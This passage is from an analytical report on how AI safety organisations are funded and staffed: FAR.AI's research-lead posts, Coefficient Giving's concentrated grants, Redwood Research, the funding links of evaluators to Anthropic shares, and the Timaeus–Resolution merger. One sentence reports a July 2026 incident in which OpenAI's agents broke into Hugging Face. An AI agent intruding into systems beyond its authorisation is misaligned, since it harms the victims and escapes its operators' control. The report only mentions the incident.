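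A lead can also direct millions of dollars in grants to outside researchers who extend her agenda, so more people can work on her subject without her having to manage them. This also depends on a funder, since FAR.AI's grantmaking money comes from a $12 million grant from Coefficient Giving.

FAR.AI measures success by whether AI companies and governments change how they act, and regards publications as useful but secondary. That would suit someone like Zellers, who feared that building one large system would leave him with too few papers. But a lead has little control over what companies and governments do. A company may ignore a sound safety method because it is expensive, or adopt it without telling anyone where the idea came from. A pod working on a problem that models don't yet have would find it especially hard to show an effect.

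FAR.AI also tells applicants that it doesn't censor its researchers. They must protect confidential information and make clear whether they are speaking for themselves or for FAR.AI. Brundage left OpenAI partly because he couldn't publish freely, and these terms would have addressed much of his complaint. But FAR.AI tests models for companies before release, so a lead may learn things she can't publish.

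### Less independence than a group leader

Pod leads answer to a manager. In another advertisement, *Head of Engineering (Research)*, FAR.AI sought someone to manage the leads, hold them accountable for their pods' progress and oversee hiring. The salary was $200,000 to $350,000 a year, a higher range than the leads'. FAR.AI warned that the job would not suit anyone who wanted to lead a research direction, so that choice is left to the pod leads.

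FAR.AI explores many directions and expands only those that show high potential. This is a sensible way to spend donors' money, but it could be hard on a team leader whose project starts slowly. The biologists whom HHMI supported looked no better than similar scientists for the first three years.

| | Research lead at FAR.AI | Group leader at the ELLIS Institute Tübingen |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | One of five listed areas, or her own agenda if FAR.AI accepts it | Any area of machine learning or AI |
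| Staff | Builds a team, while a head of engineering oversees hiring | Hires with the institute's money |
| Budget | No guaranteed amount advertised | Funding for staff, equipment and running costs, with no amount advertised |
| Length | No term advertised | Six years at first |
| Grants to outsiders | Can direct millions of dollars | None advertised |
| Measure of success | Changes in what companies and governments do | No published standard |

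FAR.AI sets no term limit, so a lead could in principle stay for 20 years, whereas EMBL would make her leave after nine. But the advertisement doesn't mention a notice period or severance pay, so she would have to negotiate any protection against losing the job early. Her legal position also depends on where she lives, because FAR.AI employs people directly only in the United States and Singapore. Elsewhere it hires them through another company or as contractors, who usually have weaker rights when the work ends.

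If Varga, the hypothetical professor, moved to FAR.AI, she might be able to keep her group after a project grant ended, because FAR.AI might have other money it could move to the group. But she would depend on its managers choosing to do that, while a group leader with core funding could rely on a contract.

FAR.AI assesses candidates through a five-day paid work trial, part of a selection process that takes each candidate about 50 hours. FHI used posts of two or three years for a similar purpose. An employer can learn in a week whether a senior researcher writes good code and is pleasant to work with, but much less about whether her research agenda will succeed.

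### How much of FAR.AI's money comes from one funder

*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* names five supporters: Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and the AI Safety Fund, which is backed by an AI industry body. FAR.AI planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year, start a technical governance team and train at least 20 fellows annually. It argued that a range of funders would help it offer "competitive, long-term positions" and withstand changes in funding conditions.

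Most of the money seems to have come from Coefficient Giving. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building* reproduces the funder's description of a three-year grant of $28,675,000, dated September 2025. If FAR.AI's total was just above $30 million, the other four supporters together gave about $1.3 million, or 4%. They may have given more, since "over $30 million" is vague and the announcement doesn't break the sum down. But Coefficient's share would be higher if the total includes its April 2025 grant to FAR.AI.

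The other funders probably couldn't replace Coefficient, whose grant pays FAR.AI almost $9.6 million a year. In one round, the AI Safety Fund divided a little over $5 million among 11 recipients, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. That is an average of about $460,000 each.

If the largest grant's three years began when Coefficient awarded it, the grant ends in September 2028, 20 months after a research lead hired in January 2027 would start. Coefficient may well renew it, but the current grant doesn't justify promising her five years.

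Coefficient described the grant as support for expanding the technical team, including internships and fellowships, and for a governance team and related costs. That is broad enough to pay for new pods, but it isn't general support. Some earlier grants were much narrower. Open Philanthropy's *FAR AI — AI Field Building* records $1.8 million over two years for events and outreach and $1.7 million over three years for a shared office. FAR.AI could not have counted on either grant to cover a shortfall in a research team's funding.

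### Redwood's grants and staff

Redwood Research has had large grants from the same funder since its early days. OpenAI asked Redwood to help analyse the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, said in an interview that organisations like Redwood clearly would not exist without philanthropy (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*).

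| Coefficient Giving's support | Amount | Length | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, four grants | $9.42 million | None given | General support |
| August 2022 | $10.7 million | 18 months | General support |
| 2023 | $5.3 million | None given | General support |
| November 2025 | $36 million | None reported | None reported |
| 2026 | More than $70 million | Two years | None reported |

Open Philanthropy gave Redwood only general support from 2021 to 2023, so Redwood could change its plans and keep its staff. The $36 million figure comes from Smith, who does not state the grant's length or any restrictions on it. It is also unclear whether the more than $70 million that Coefficient reported in September 2026 includes any of the $36 million.

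Redwood's grants have varied greatly in size. The 2023 grant was half the size of the previous one, though it may have covered a shorter period. The 2022 grant provided about $7.1 million a year, and the 2026 one provides at least $35 million. Someone who joined Redwood in 2022 could not have predicted either change. The 2026 grant gives Redwood far more money for senior staff, but only for two years.

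Less is known about who has stayed. Longterm Wiki's *Redwood Research*, a machine-compiled page that may contain errors, records that Redwood had ten staff in September 2021 and that Buck Shlegeris became chief executive in 2024. The page cites his blog for events at Redwood in 2021 and 2022, so he was probably promoted from within. One promotion is little evidence of how many team leaders have left, and small non-profits rarely announce departures.

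Some departures do not worry Berger. He told Smith that government AI institutes had struggled to keep staff, and that regulators might later hire people who had built their expertise at organisations like Redwood. A funder with this view could count a team leader's move to government as a success, even if it left her former colleagues without a leader.

### What several funders protect against

A second funder is most useful when the first one fails, as FTX did, or loses interest in a subject. Having two funders also makes it easier for an institute to refuse a funder's request to change topic.

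Suppose an institute has five equal funders, each with a 10% chance of refusing to renew in a given year, whatever the others decide. The chance that at least one refuses is 41%, but the chance that all five refuse is one in 100,000. An institute with only one such funder has a 10% chance of losing all its income. On average, both lose a tenth of their income. The institute with five funders has small cuts more often, but a small cut might mean a team loses one engineer, while losing the only funder could close the team.

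FAR.AI's position is closer to that of an organization with a single funder. If Coefficient withdrew, the four supporters who provided 4% of the money would not save many jobs, even if they stayed. Resolution is similarly dependent. In *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, it names Coefficient as its sole funder at first and hopes to raise money from a mixture of sources later.

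Having more funders takes more staff time. Coefficient estimates that its investigation takes about 20 hours of an applicant's time. If five funders each required that much, an institute would spend 100 hours on every round, or about two and a half weeks of one person's work. That is manageable for an organisation of 40 people, but the total excludes failed applications, progress reports and finding donors, and each restricted grant needs separate accounting. FAR.AI prefers research leads who are comfortable writing grant proposals, which suggests that they do some of this work themselves.

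Small grants also bring in less money for the time they take. If an average AI Safety Fund grant took 20 hours, as Coefficient's $28.7 million did, FAR.AI would raise about 60 times as much per hour from Coefficient. FAR.AI's director therefore has good reason to concentrate on the largest funder, even if she would prefer to have several.

More donors may not solve this, because many of them will rely on the same advisers. A recruitment post for Coefficient Giving, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance within several years, and a tiny number of people able to find and check projects for them. A new grantmaker at Coefficient would probably direct more than $30 million in her first year. The post was meant to attract applicants, so it may exaggerate the shortage. But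 if ten donors follow one adviser's recommendations, a research group that the adviser dislikes could lose funding from all of them.

### The stock market listings

Much of the expected money depends on AI companies. In September 2026 Berger told Smith that the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI could add "$40-ish billion dollars a year" to American philanthropy. He based this on an estimate by Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, that the listings would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. If donors gave away 10% of that a year, they would give $37 billion, as much as four or five Gates Foundations give. At 5% they would give half as much.

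The projection covers every cause, from global health to the arts, and Berger said he had "basically no idea" how much Coefficient would receive. But even 5% of $40 billion would be $2 billion a year for AI safety, roughly double what Coefficient expected to commit to the field in 2026.

One of the two listings has since happened. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and the company raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The offer price of $83 valued Anthropic at about $1.1 trillion on its existing shares (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026). The shares opened at $111.50 and closed at just over $97 (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026), so a donor who had planned a gift around the opening price would have had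 13% less to give at the close.

OpenAI has not gone public. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it an "ill-advised moment to go public" and postponed the listing to 2027 (Garfinkle, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, 2026). By December, OpenAI expected to list in the first half of 2027. Investors had shown less interest than it had hoped, so it had also cut its private fundraising target from $30 billion to at most $20 billion, and the valuation it wanted from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026).

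Anthropic's shareholders can't give away all their new wealth yet either. Most existing holders must wait up to 180 days before selling, until about mid-May 2027. Co-founders and anyone with more than 0.5% of the company may have to wait a year. The Tech Portal reports some exceptions, including one that let employees other than the founders sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day. Donors can promise money sooner, but an institute can't pay salaries with shares that can't be sold yet.

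The share price could also fall before then. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing, and had revenue of about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If its revenue no longer grows quickly, the company will struggle to pay for its commitments, and its shareholders will have much less to donate.

### Can evaluators depend on the companies they test?

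Some critics think this wealth compromises the people who check AI companies. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) argued that independent scrutiny of the leading AI companies was becoming a "derivative" of their valuations, meaning that the budgets of outside evaluators rise and fall with the share prices of the companies they evaluate.

Bass (2026) made a much stronger accusation in a post on X about METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. He wrote it shortly after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. Bass claimed that Dustin Moskovitz had put Anthropic shares worth more than $7 billion into the Good Ventures Foundation, that the foundation was the main funder of METR and similar groups, and that none of them could therefore risk harming Anthropic. He concluded that METR was "on Anthropic's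 payroll" and called for a congressional investigation.

Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* relayed the charge without checking it, but added useful figures. Forbes had reported that Moskovitz and Cari Tuna moved an Anthropic stake into a non-profit in early 2025. Forbes later put the stake at no more than 0.8% of the company, which would have been worth up to $7.7 billion in May 2026, when investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion. So Bass's figure is possible, but it is the upper limit.

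His claim that the shares make up most of the foundation's portfolio looks doubtful. The foundation's latest available tax filing showed assets of $10.1 billion and did not list Anthropic by name. If the rest of the portfolio kept its value, even a stake of $7.7 billion would be less than half of the total. With a stake that large, a fall in Anthropic's shares could still affect the foundation's giving.

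Moskovitz replied that the shares are entirely in the foundation and bring "no personal benefit". That answers the suspicion that he is enriching himself, but not the point about dependence, because a foundation whose shares lose value has less to give. Berger replied that the shares had not literally gone to Coefficient Giving, which is legally separate from Good Ventures but still gets most of its money from the same couple. Berger also told Smith that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", though one of Coefficient's co-founders, Holden Karnofsky, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

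METR refuses money from AI companies, although the companies give it substantial free use of their models for testing. A company therefore can't cut METR's budget after an unfavorable report, but the report could still lower the value of a donor's shares.

FAR.AI's record is some evidence against the claim that groups with this funding can't criticise Anthropic. FAR.AI advertised that it had found "major issues" with a new Anthropic model on the day of its release, and evidently thought this would attract applicants. But this is one case, reported by FAR.AI itself, and it probably dates from when the stake was worth far less than now.

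A conflict of interest could also make an evaluator too harsh. When Redwood investigated OpenAI, Redwood's main funder had close financial ties to people who owned shares in OpenAI's chief competitor. There is no sign that this influenced Redwood's findings, but OpenAI could have pointed to those ties if it had disliked the findings.

The accusation of bias is hard to prove or refute, because nobody can observe the report that an evaluator with different funders would have written. The effect on budgets is easier to predict and requires no bad faith. Suppose an evaluator finds a fault so serious that Anthropic's shares lose half their value. Governments would probably want more testing, but donors who held those shares would have less money to pay for it. Funding from a hundred Anthropic employees would offer the evaluator little protection, since they would all lose money on the same day.

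FAR.AI's supporters have some of the same weakness. Moskovitz owns a stake in Anthropic, and Chen suspects that Jaan Tallinn, who backs the Survival and Flourishing Fund, is also heavily invested in AI. An industry body supports the AI Safety Fund, and a former Google chief executive funds Schmidt Sciences. Google owns more than $100 billion of Anthropic. These fortunes would probably fall together in a slump, though not all by the same amount.

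Donors could reduce the problem by selling AI shares and diversifying, once they are free to sell. If the foundation owns more than 0.5% of Anthropic, it may have to wait until November 2027. Coefficient has also promised future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments to a malaria charity, according to Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). Safety groups would therefore gain less from a rise in those investments, though the promise may not cover the Anthropic shares. A grant paid in full at the start would also protect a research team against a later fall in the donor's shares.

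## Timaeus and Resolution: from a small non-profit to a $160 million grant

Like FAR.AI and Redwood, Resolution depends on Coefficient Giving. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) quotes Coefficient Giving's chief executive calling the $160 million award "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet". Timaeus, an AI safety non-profit that is now part of Resolution, had started less than three years earlier, in October 2023, with four people and an initial budget of $145,000.

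### Timaeus on short grants

The founders of Timaeus wanted to understand how structure forms inside an AI model during training. Their main tool was singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics that Sumio Watanabe founded. They hoped to find the moments when a model's internal workings change abruptly, so that developers could catch a dangerous ability as it formed. Timaeus acknowledged at its launch that nobody knew how common such changes were, or whether they were a good target for safety work.

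In one version of the launch announcement, Timaeus named Daniel Murfet as its research director, although he still worked at the University of Melbourne. The initial budget came to about $36,000 per person, so it must have helped that its most senior member had a university post. Murfet had plenty of experience running an academic group, but he wrote under the announcement that building a scientific institution was "a next-level problem", and he asked to meet people who had done it.

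Nearly all of Timaeus's initial funding came from a $142,000 grant through Manifund. Evan Hubinger was one of the four people who led the grant and also advised Timaeus. According to Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where*, Timaeus's executive director, Jesse Hoogland, credits the grant with letting the research start months earlier. Manifund also believes that public comments from Hubinger and another grantmaker probably helped Timaeus raise more money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Manifund has an interest in that conclusion, but a group with no track record does need someone to vouch for it.

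In February 2024 Timaeus had enough money to last until October. It was short of senior researchers who could set a direction and lead projects, and it paid well below the usual rates in AI safety. Its staff accepted this because they believed in the work, but Timaeus expected to lose excellent researchers over low pay in the long run. Having only eight months of runway must also have made hiring harder, since few people would leave a permanent job for it. Timaeus hoped to extend its runway from six months to about a year through *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, an application for further funding.

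Timaeus was better funded in 2025, with about $2.5 million for the year and a staff of eight that it expected to grow to 12. Good Ventures' *Timaeus* records two grants for operating expenses that January, totaling $1,557,000. If Timaeus counted all of that towards 2025, one funder supplied about 62% of its budget.

That year Timaeus advertised full-time jobs at $70,000 to $140,000, with health cover and five weeks' holiday. One was for a research lead, who would start new lines of work within the existing agenda and mentor other staff. FAR.AI's salary range for a similar post started at $170,000.

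The jobs Timaeus advertised for 2026 were less secure. It offered research scientists and engineers $50 to $100 an hour as contractors, on grants of six months to a year. It hoped to keep successful contractors for longer but couldn't promise this until it had more funding. The hourly rates were based on salaries of $80,000 to $160,000, plus about 30% to make up for the lack of health insurance and paid leave, so pay had risen slightly.

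### The merger

Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* that Timaeus joined researchers from the alignment team at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in June 2026 to form a new non-profit called Sequent. Two weeks later it changed its name to Resolution. Irving wrote in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform* that the founders had discovered that a friend and former colleague of his had launched a company called Sequent about a month before the non-profit launched.

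Irving leads the research. The other founders include Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau from AISI's alignment team, and Murfet, who gave up tenure to work at Timaeus, according to Resolution. Three of the four people on Timaeus's original core team are founders of Resolution, so the non-profit kept most of its leaders through nearly three years of short grants. AISI fared worse from the merger, losing its chief scientist and several alignment researchers to Resolution.

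Resolution plans to have 40 to 80 full-time staff by about June 2028. Many will work in person in Berkeley, and others will work remotely from London, Melbourne and elsewhere. This suits Irving, who left London for family reasons, and lets Murfet's Australian colleagues keep their jobs without emigrating.

### Several bets under one employer

The founders think most safety methods at AI companies are reactive. The methods work, but nobody can say in advance when they will fail. Resolution wants grounds for confidence before anyone trains a superintelligent system, one far more capable than people. One possibility is a proof that, with enough training and data, a method reduces the chance of unsafe behaviour to a tolerable level. Resolution hopes to prove this under simplifying assumptions and then make actual training match those assumptions more closely. It doesn't expect to prove it for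 real neural networks.

No single approach seems likely to succeed, so Resolution plans to run several at once. These may include game theory, Timaeus's learning theory, and scalable oversight, meaning methods for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. In debate, one such method, two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a judge. Learning theory might help here, because debate is useless if a safe outcome is possible in theory but training never reaches it.

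The founders want these researchers to have the same employer partly because they think time is short. If separate organisations exchange ideas every six months and superintelligence arrives in three years, they will have about six chances to learn from each other. People in one building can exchange ideas every day. A large employer can also spread the cost of computer security across all its teams. AI companies may refuse to share their newest models with outsiders who can't protect them, so good security may give Resolution access that a small group could not get.

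A handful of research directors will lead the areas and report to Irving. They will have "substantial autonomy" over research direction, team culture and hiring. That gives them two of a group leader's three powers, choosing the direction and hiring the staff. Resolution has not said whether they will also have the third, control of a budget. It plans to spend heavily on computing, so a director without a budget could hire a team and still have to ask Irving before running an expensive experiment.

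Resolution recruits senior people partly by letting them work on their own subject. It has no fixed list of research areas, and the final selection depends on which directors join. It also publishes openly by default, after checking for results that someone could misuse.

The founders considered joining an AI company instead. They decided against it because they may find that alignment is harder than people hope, and it would be easier to say so loudly from outside. They also thought that urgent work on the next model would gradually absorb them. They worry that the same thing could happen at Resolution, and hope to prevent it by making a variety of approaches part of the culture from the start, though a director might prefer to have her freedom written into a contract.

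### Using AI to speed up research

Resolution intends to spend much of its money on AI systems that do research. Coding agents have been good enough to run experiments since late 2025, and in 2026 AI systems began to make real progress in mathematics. Much of the early work will be mundane, such as writing instructions for coding agents and using one company's model to check the results of another's.

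The founders argue that theory makes this safer because researchers can check both whether the mathematics behind an AI system's idea holds and whether experiments agree with it. An idea that is wrong but looks impressive is less likely to pass both checks. But a proof about a simplified model can't guarantee anything about a real one, and the founders say they are not confident that automation will work in time.

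The founders also think that today's systems lack judgement about which theorems to prove and which experiments to run. People acquire this judgement through long experience and close mentoring. If the founders are right, automation makes senior researchers more valuable, because each can direct more work. Automation could also reduce the number of junior people they need.

### The $160 million grant

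Resolution initially sought to raise $100 million to $150 million. Coefficient Giving confirmed its award six weeks after their first conversation. The $108 million base falls within that range, and a further $52 million, which depends on hiring and computing needs, would bring the total to $160 million, more than Resolution first sought.

Resolution's hiring condition should be easier to meet than the Future of Humanity Institute's was, because no university faculty controls Resolution's appointments. But its announcement gives no hiring targets or deadline, so a candidate can't judge how likely Resolution is to receive the third of the grant that depends on hiring.

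Resolution also doesn't say how long the grant lasts. Two other large awards that Coefficient made in 2026 last two years (Redwood) and three years (Epoch AI), so a similar length is a reasonable guess. The table shows how much base money there would be for each staff member per year.

| Assumed length of grant | With 40 staff | With 80 staff |
|---|---|---|
| Two years | $1.35 million | $675,000 |
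| Three years | $900,000 | $450,000 |
| Four years | $675,000 | $338,000 |

These amounts have to cover everything, including salaries, computing, offices and a small budget for grants to outside researchers, but they are still very large by academic standards. With 40 staff and a three-year grant, Resolution could spend as much on each person as Varga, the invented professor, spent on her whole group of seven.

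The base looks much tighter with 80 staff, because Resolution pays well. Resolution's *Research Scientist, Philosophy Program* lists five salary levels in Berkeley, from $236,000 to $930,000. Someone who can lead a large and loosely defined area would probably start at $451,000. Over a three-year grant, salaries for 80 such people would use up the whole base and leave nothing for computing. Most staff will cost less than that, but Resolution would probably still need the conditional money, which would raise its funding to about $667,000 per person per year.

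Staff numbers will also take time to grow. If they rose steadily from 30 to 80 over two years, the average would be 55, and the base would provide about $980,000 per person per year. But at that rate, Resolution would have spent the whole base by the time it reached 80 staff. It mentions the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's stock market listing as possible sources of new money. Until it finds a second funder, every team depends on whether Coefficient Giving renews its funding.

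The salaries also provide some security. Three years at $451,000 pays slightly more before tax than nine years at $150,000, so a researcher who saves carefully could leave Resolution with enough to live on for several years. Her savings could not cover the salaries of an engineer and four scientists, however, so the high pay protects her household much better than her group.

The philosophy advertisement gives no end date for the job. It lists health insurance, five weeks' holiday and a pension contribution of 4% of salary, but no guaranteed notice or severance pay. Resolution has not published separate terms for its research directors.

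### The argument from short timelines

Resolution's case for speed and scale, if correct, is also a case against spending safety money on permanent posts, although Resolution doesn't argue against such posts in themselves. The founders believe that superintelligence may arrive within the next few years, and research that finishes afterwards may be too late to affect how anyone builds it. A funder should therefore want as much good research as possible now, and money reserved for a salary in 2040 isn't available for computing in 2027.

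A simple calculation gives an idea of how much this matters. Suppose superintelligence has the same chance, h, of arriving in any year, and that a year of research is useful only if superintelligence has not arrived by the time the year begins. A post that lasts T years then provides, on average, this many useful years:

useful years = (1 − (1 − h)^T) / h

| Chance of arrival each year | Three-year post | Nine-year post | Thirty-year post |
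|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.4 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| 5% | 2.9 | 7.4 | 15.7 |

If superintelligence has a 20% chance of arriving each year, a 30-year post provides, on average, less than one more useful year than a nine-year post. Someone with this view has little reason to pay for lifetime security. The case against nine-year posts is weaker, since they still provide almost two more useful years than three-year posts. However, a funder that set aside all nine years' money at the start could expect more than half of it to be unspent when superintelligence arrived.

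At 5% a year, the lifetime post looks far better. The disagreement is therefore partly about forecasting, and a funder unsure of the date has reason to pay for both kinds of post.

Some people don't think everything will change so quickly. STABL's *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announces another new non-profit, argues that how fast people and organisations change will limit AI's effects on society more than how fast AI itself progresses. STABL also regards alignment as only one part of managing the risks. If STABL is right about the speed of change, research that takes ten years could still be useful.

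Even if the 20% figure is right, there is a 51% chance that superintelligence will not have arrived when a three-year grant ends. A researcher who gave up tenure for that grant would then be more likely than not to need another job while her work still mattered. A guaranteed wind-down would reduce this risk for much less than the cost of a lifetime post.

Another drawback of moving fast is that Resolution does not currently plan to recruit researchers who still need substantial mentoring. It admits that it may reduce opportunities for them and worsen the shortage of experienced people who could found other organisations. It adds that healthy sciences have usually depended on contact between generations, and asks for ideas about postdoc-like positions. These effects matter little if superintelligence arrives in 2028, but if it arrives in 2040, the field will lack people it could have trained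 by then.

### Theorists who need more time

The clearest example of slow research inside Resolution is its agent foundations team. It includes Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, who left MIRI in 2024 after its leaders lost confidence that such work could succeed in time. The other members are Jeremy Gillen, Sam Eisenstat and Kaarel Hänni. They are trying to develop new theory about how minds work, including what concepts are and when one agent should trust another. They joined Resolution at least two years after MIRI's decision.

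The team largely agrees with MIRI about the timing. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen writes that the team's work, like most other safety research, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon. He considers efforts to delay or stop the race more important in general, but he also sees value in "continuing to chip away at the knowledge needed for alignment".

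Gillen's position is more coherent than it may sound. A theory that needs 12 years to mature can help only if superintelligence takes at least that long, so anyone who funds the theory is betting on that possibility. Funding the theorists for only two or three years then makes little sense, because they would lose their jobs in exactly the case where their work could help. A funder should support them for long enough to finish, unless it is confident of short timelines, in which case it should not fund them at all.

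Resolution's founders are more hopeful that such work could help soon. They expect some deep ideas from agent foundations to improve the training of existing language models, even if the full theory is unfinished. Gillen wants to find out whether AI can speed up the team's research, but isn't sure how much it will help. He thinks curiosity is necessary too, because without it researchers easily drift away from the problems that confuse them most. A manager who demands a usable result every six months would probably encourage that drift.

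The team is joining with reservations. Gillen had feared that Resolution's work on automation might make AI systems more capable in general and so leave less time. His best guess is that Resolution will avoid such research, but he says that joining does not mean the team endorses everything else there. He expects to disagree with other parts of the organisation about priorities, and Resolution plans to publish some of those discussions.

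Unlike MIRI, Resolution wants a range of approaches and hired the team knowing its doubts. But Resolution also believes that superintelligence may be a few years away, and if that belief grew stronger, agent foundations would be an obvious place to cut. Several years of funding in the team's own name would protect it best, but neither Gillen nor Resolution mentions any.

### Hiring and results so far

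In about two months, Resolution raised its grant, merged with Timaeus, secured an office and grew to nearly 30 staff, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*. Timaeus had expected to have up to 12 people in 2025, so a good part of this growth may have come from the merger. A job listing on Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* describes Resolution as growing to more than 60 staff in six months, but an AI system wrote the description, which may contain errors. If it is accurate, Resolution will pass the middle of its two-year staffing range well ahead of schedule and spend its base funding faster.

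It was also looking for a chief operating officer to manage hiring, divide money between research areas and help raise roughly ten times as much funding. That person could have considerable influence over each research director's budget. A philosophy team was also recruiting people to study questions such as what honesty means for an AI model and which kinds of reasoning people should leave to machines. Early members will help set the team's agenda.

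It is too soon to judge Resolution by its research, so Timaeus's record is more informative. In early 2024, Timaeus hoped to apply its methods to GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, by the end of the year. By February 2025, it reported scaling them to models with billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. In its advertisement for 2026, Timaeus described work on models with up to 20 billion parameters and on ways to control which structures form during training.

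That is fast progress for a team that started with $145,000, though Timaeus reported it itself, and it concerns the size of the models more than their safety. Resolution's founders applied a harder test in June 2026, when they wrote that none of the existing non-profits working on alignment theory had yet changed how companies train their largest models.
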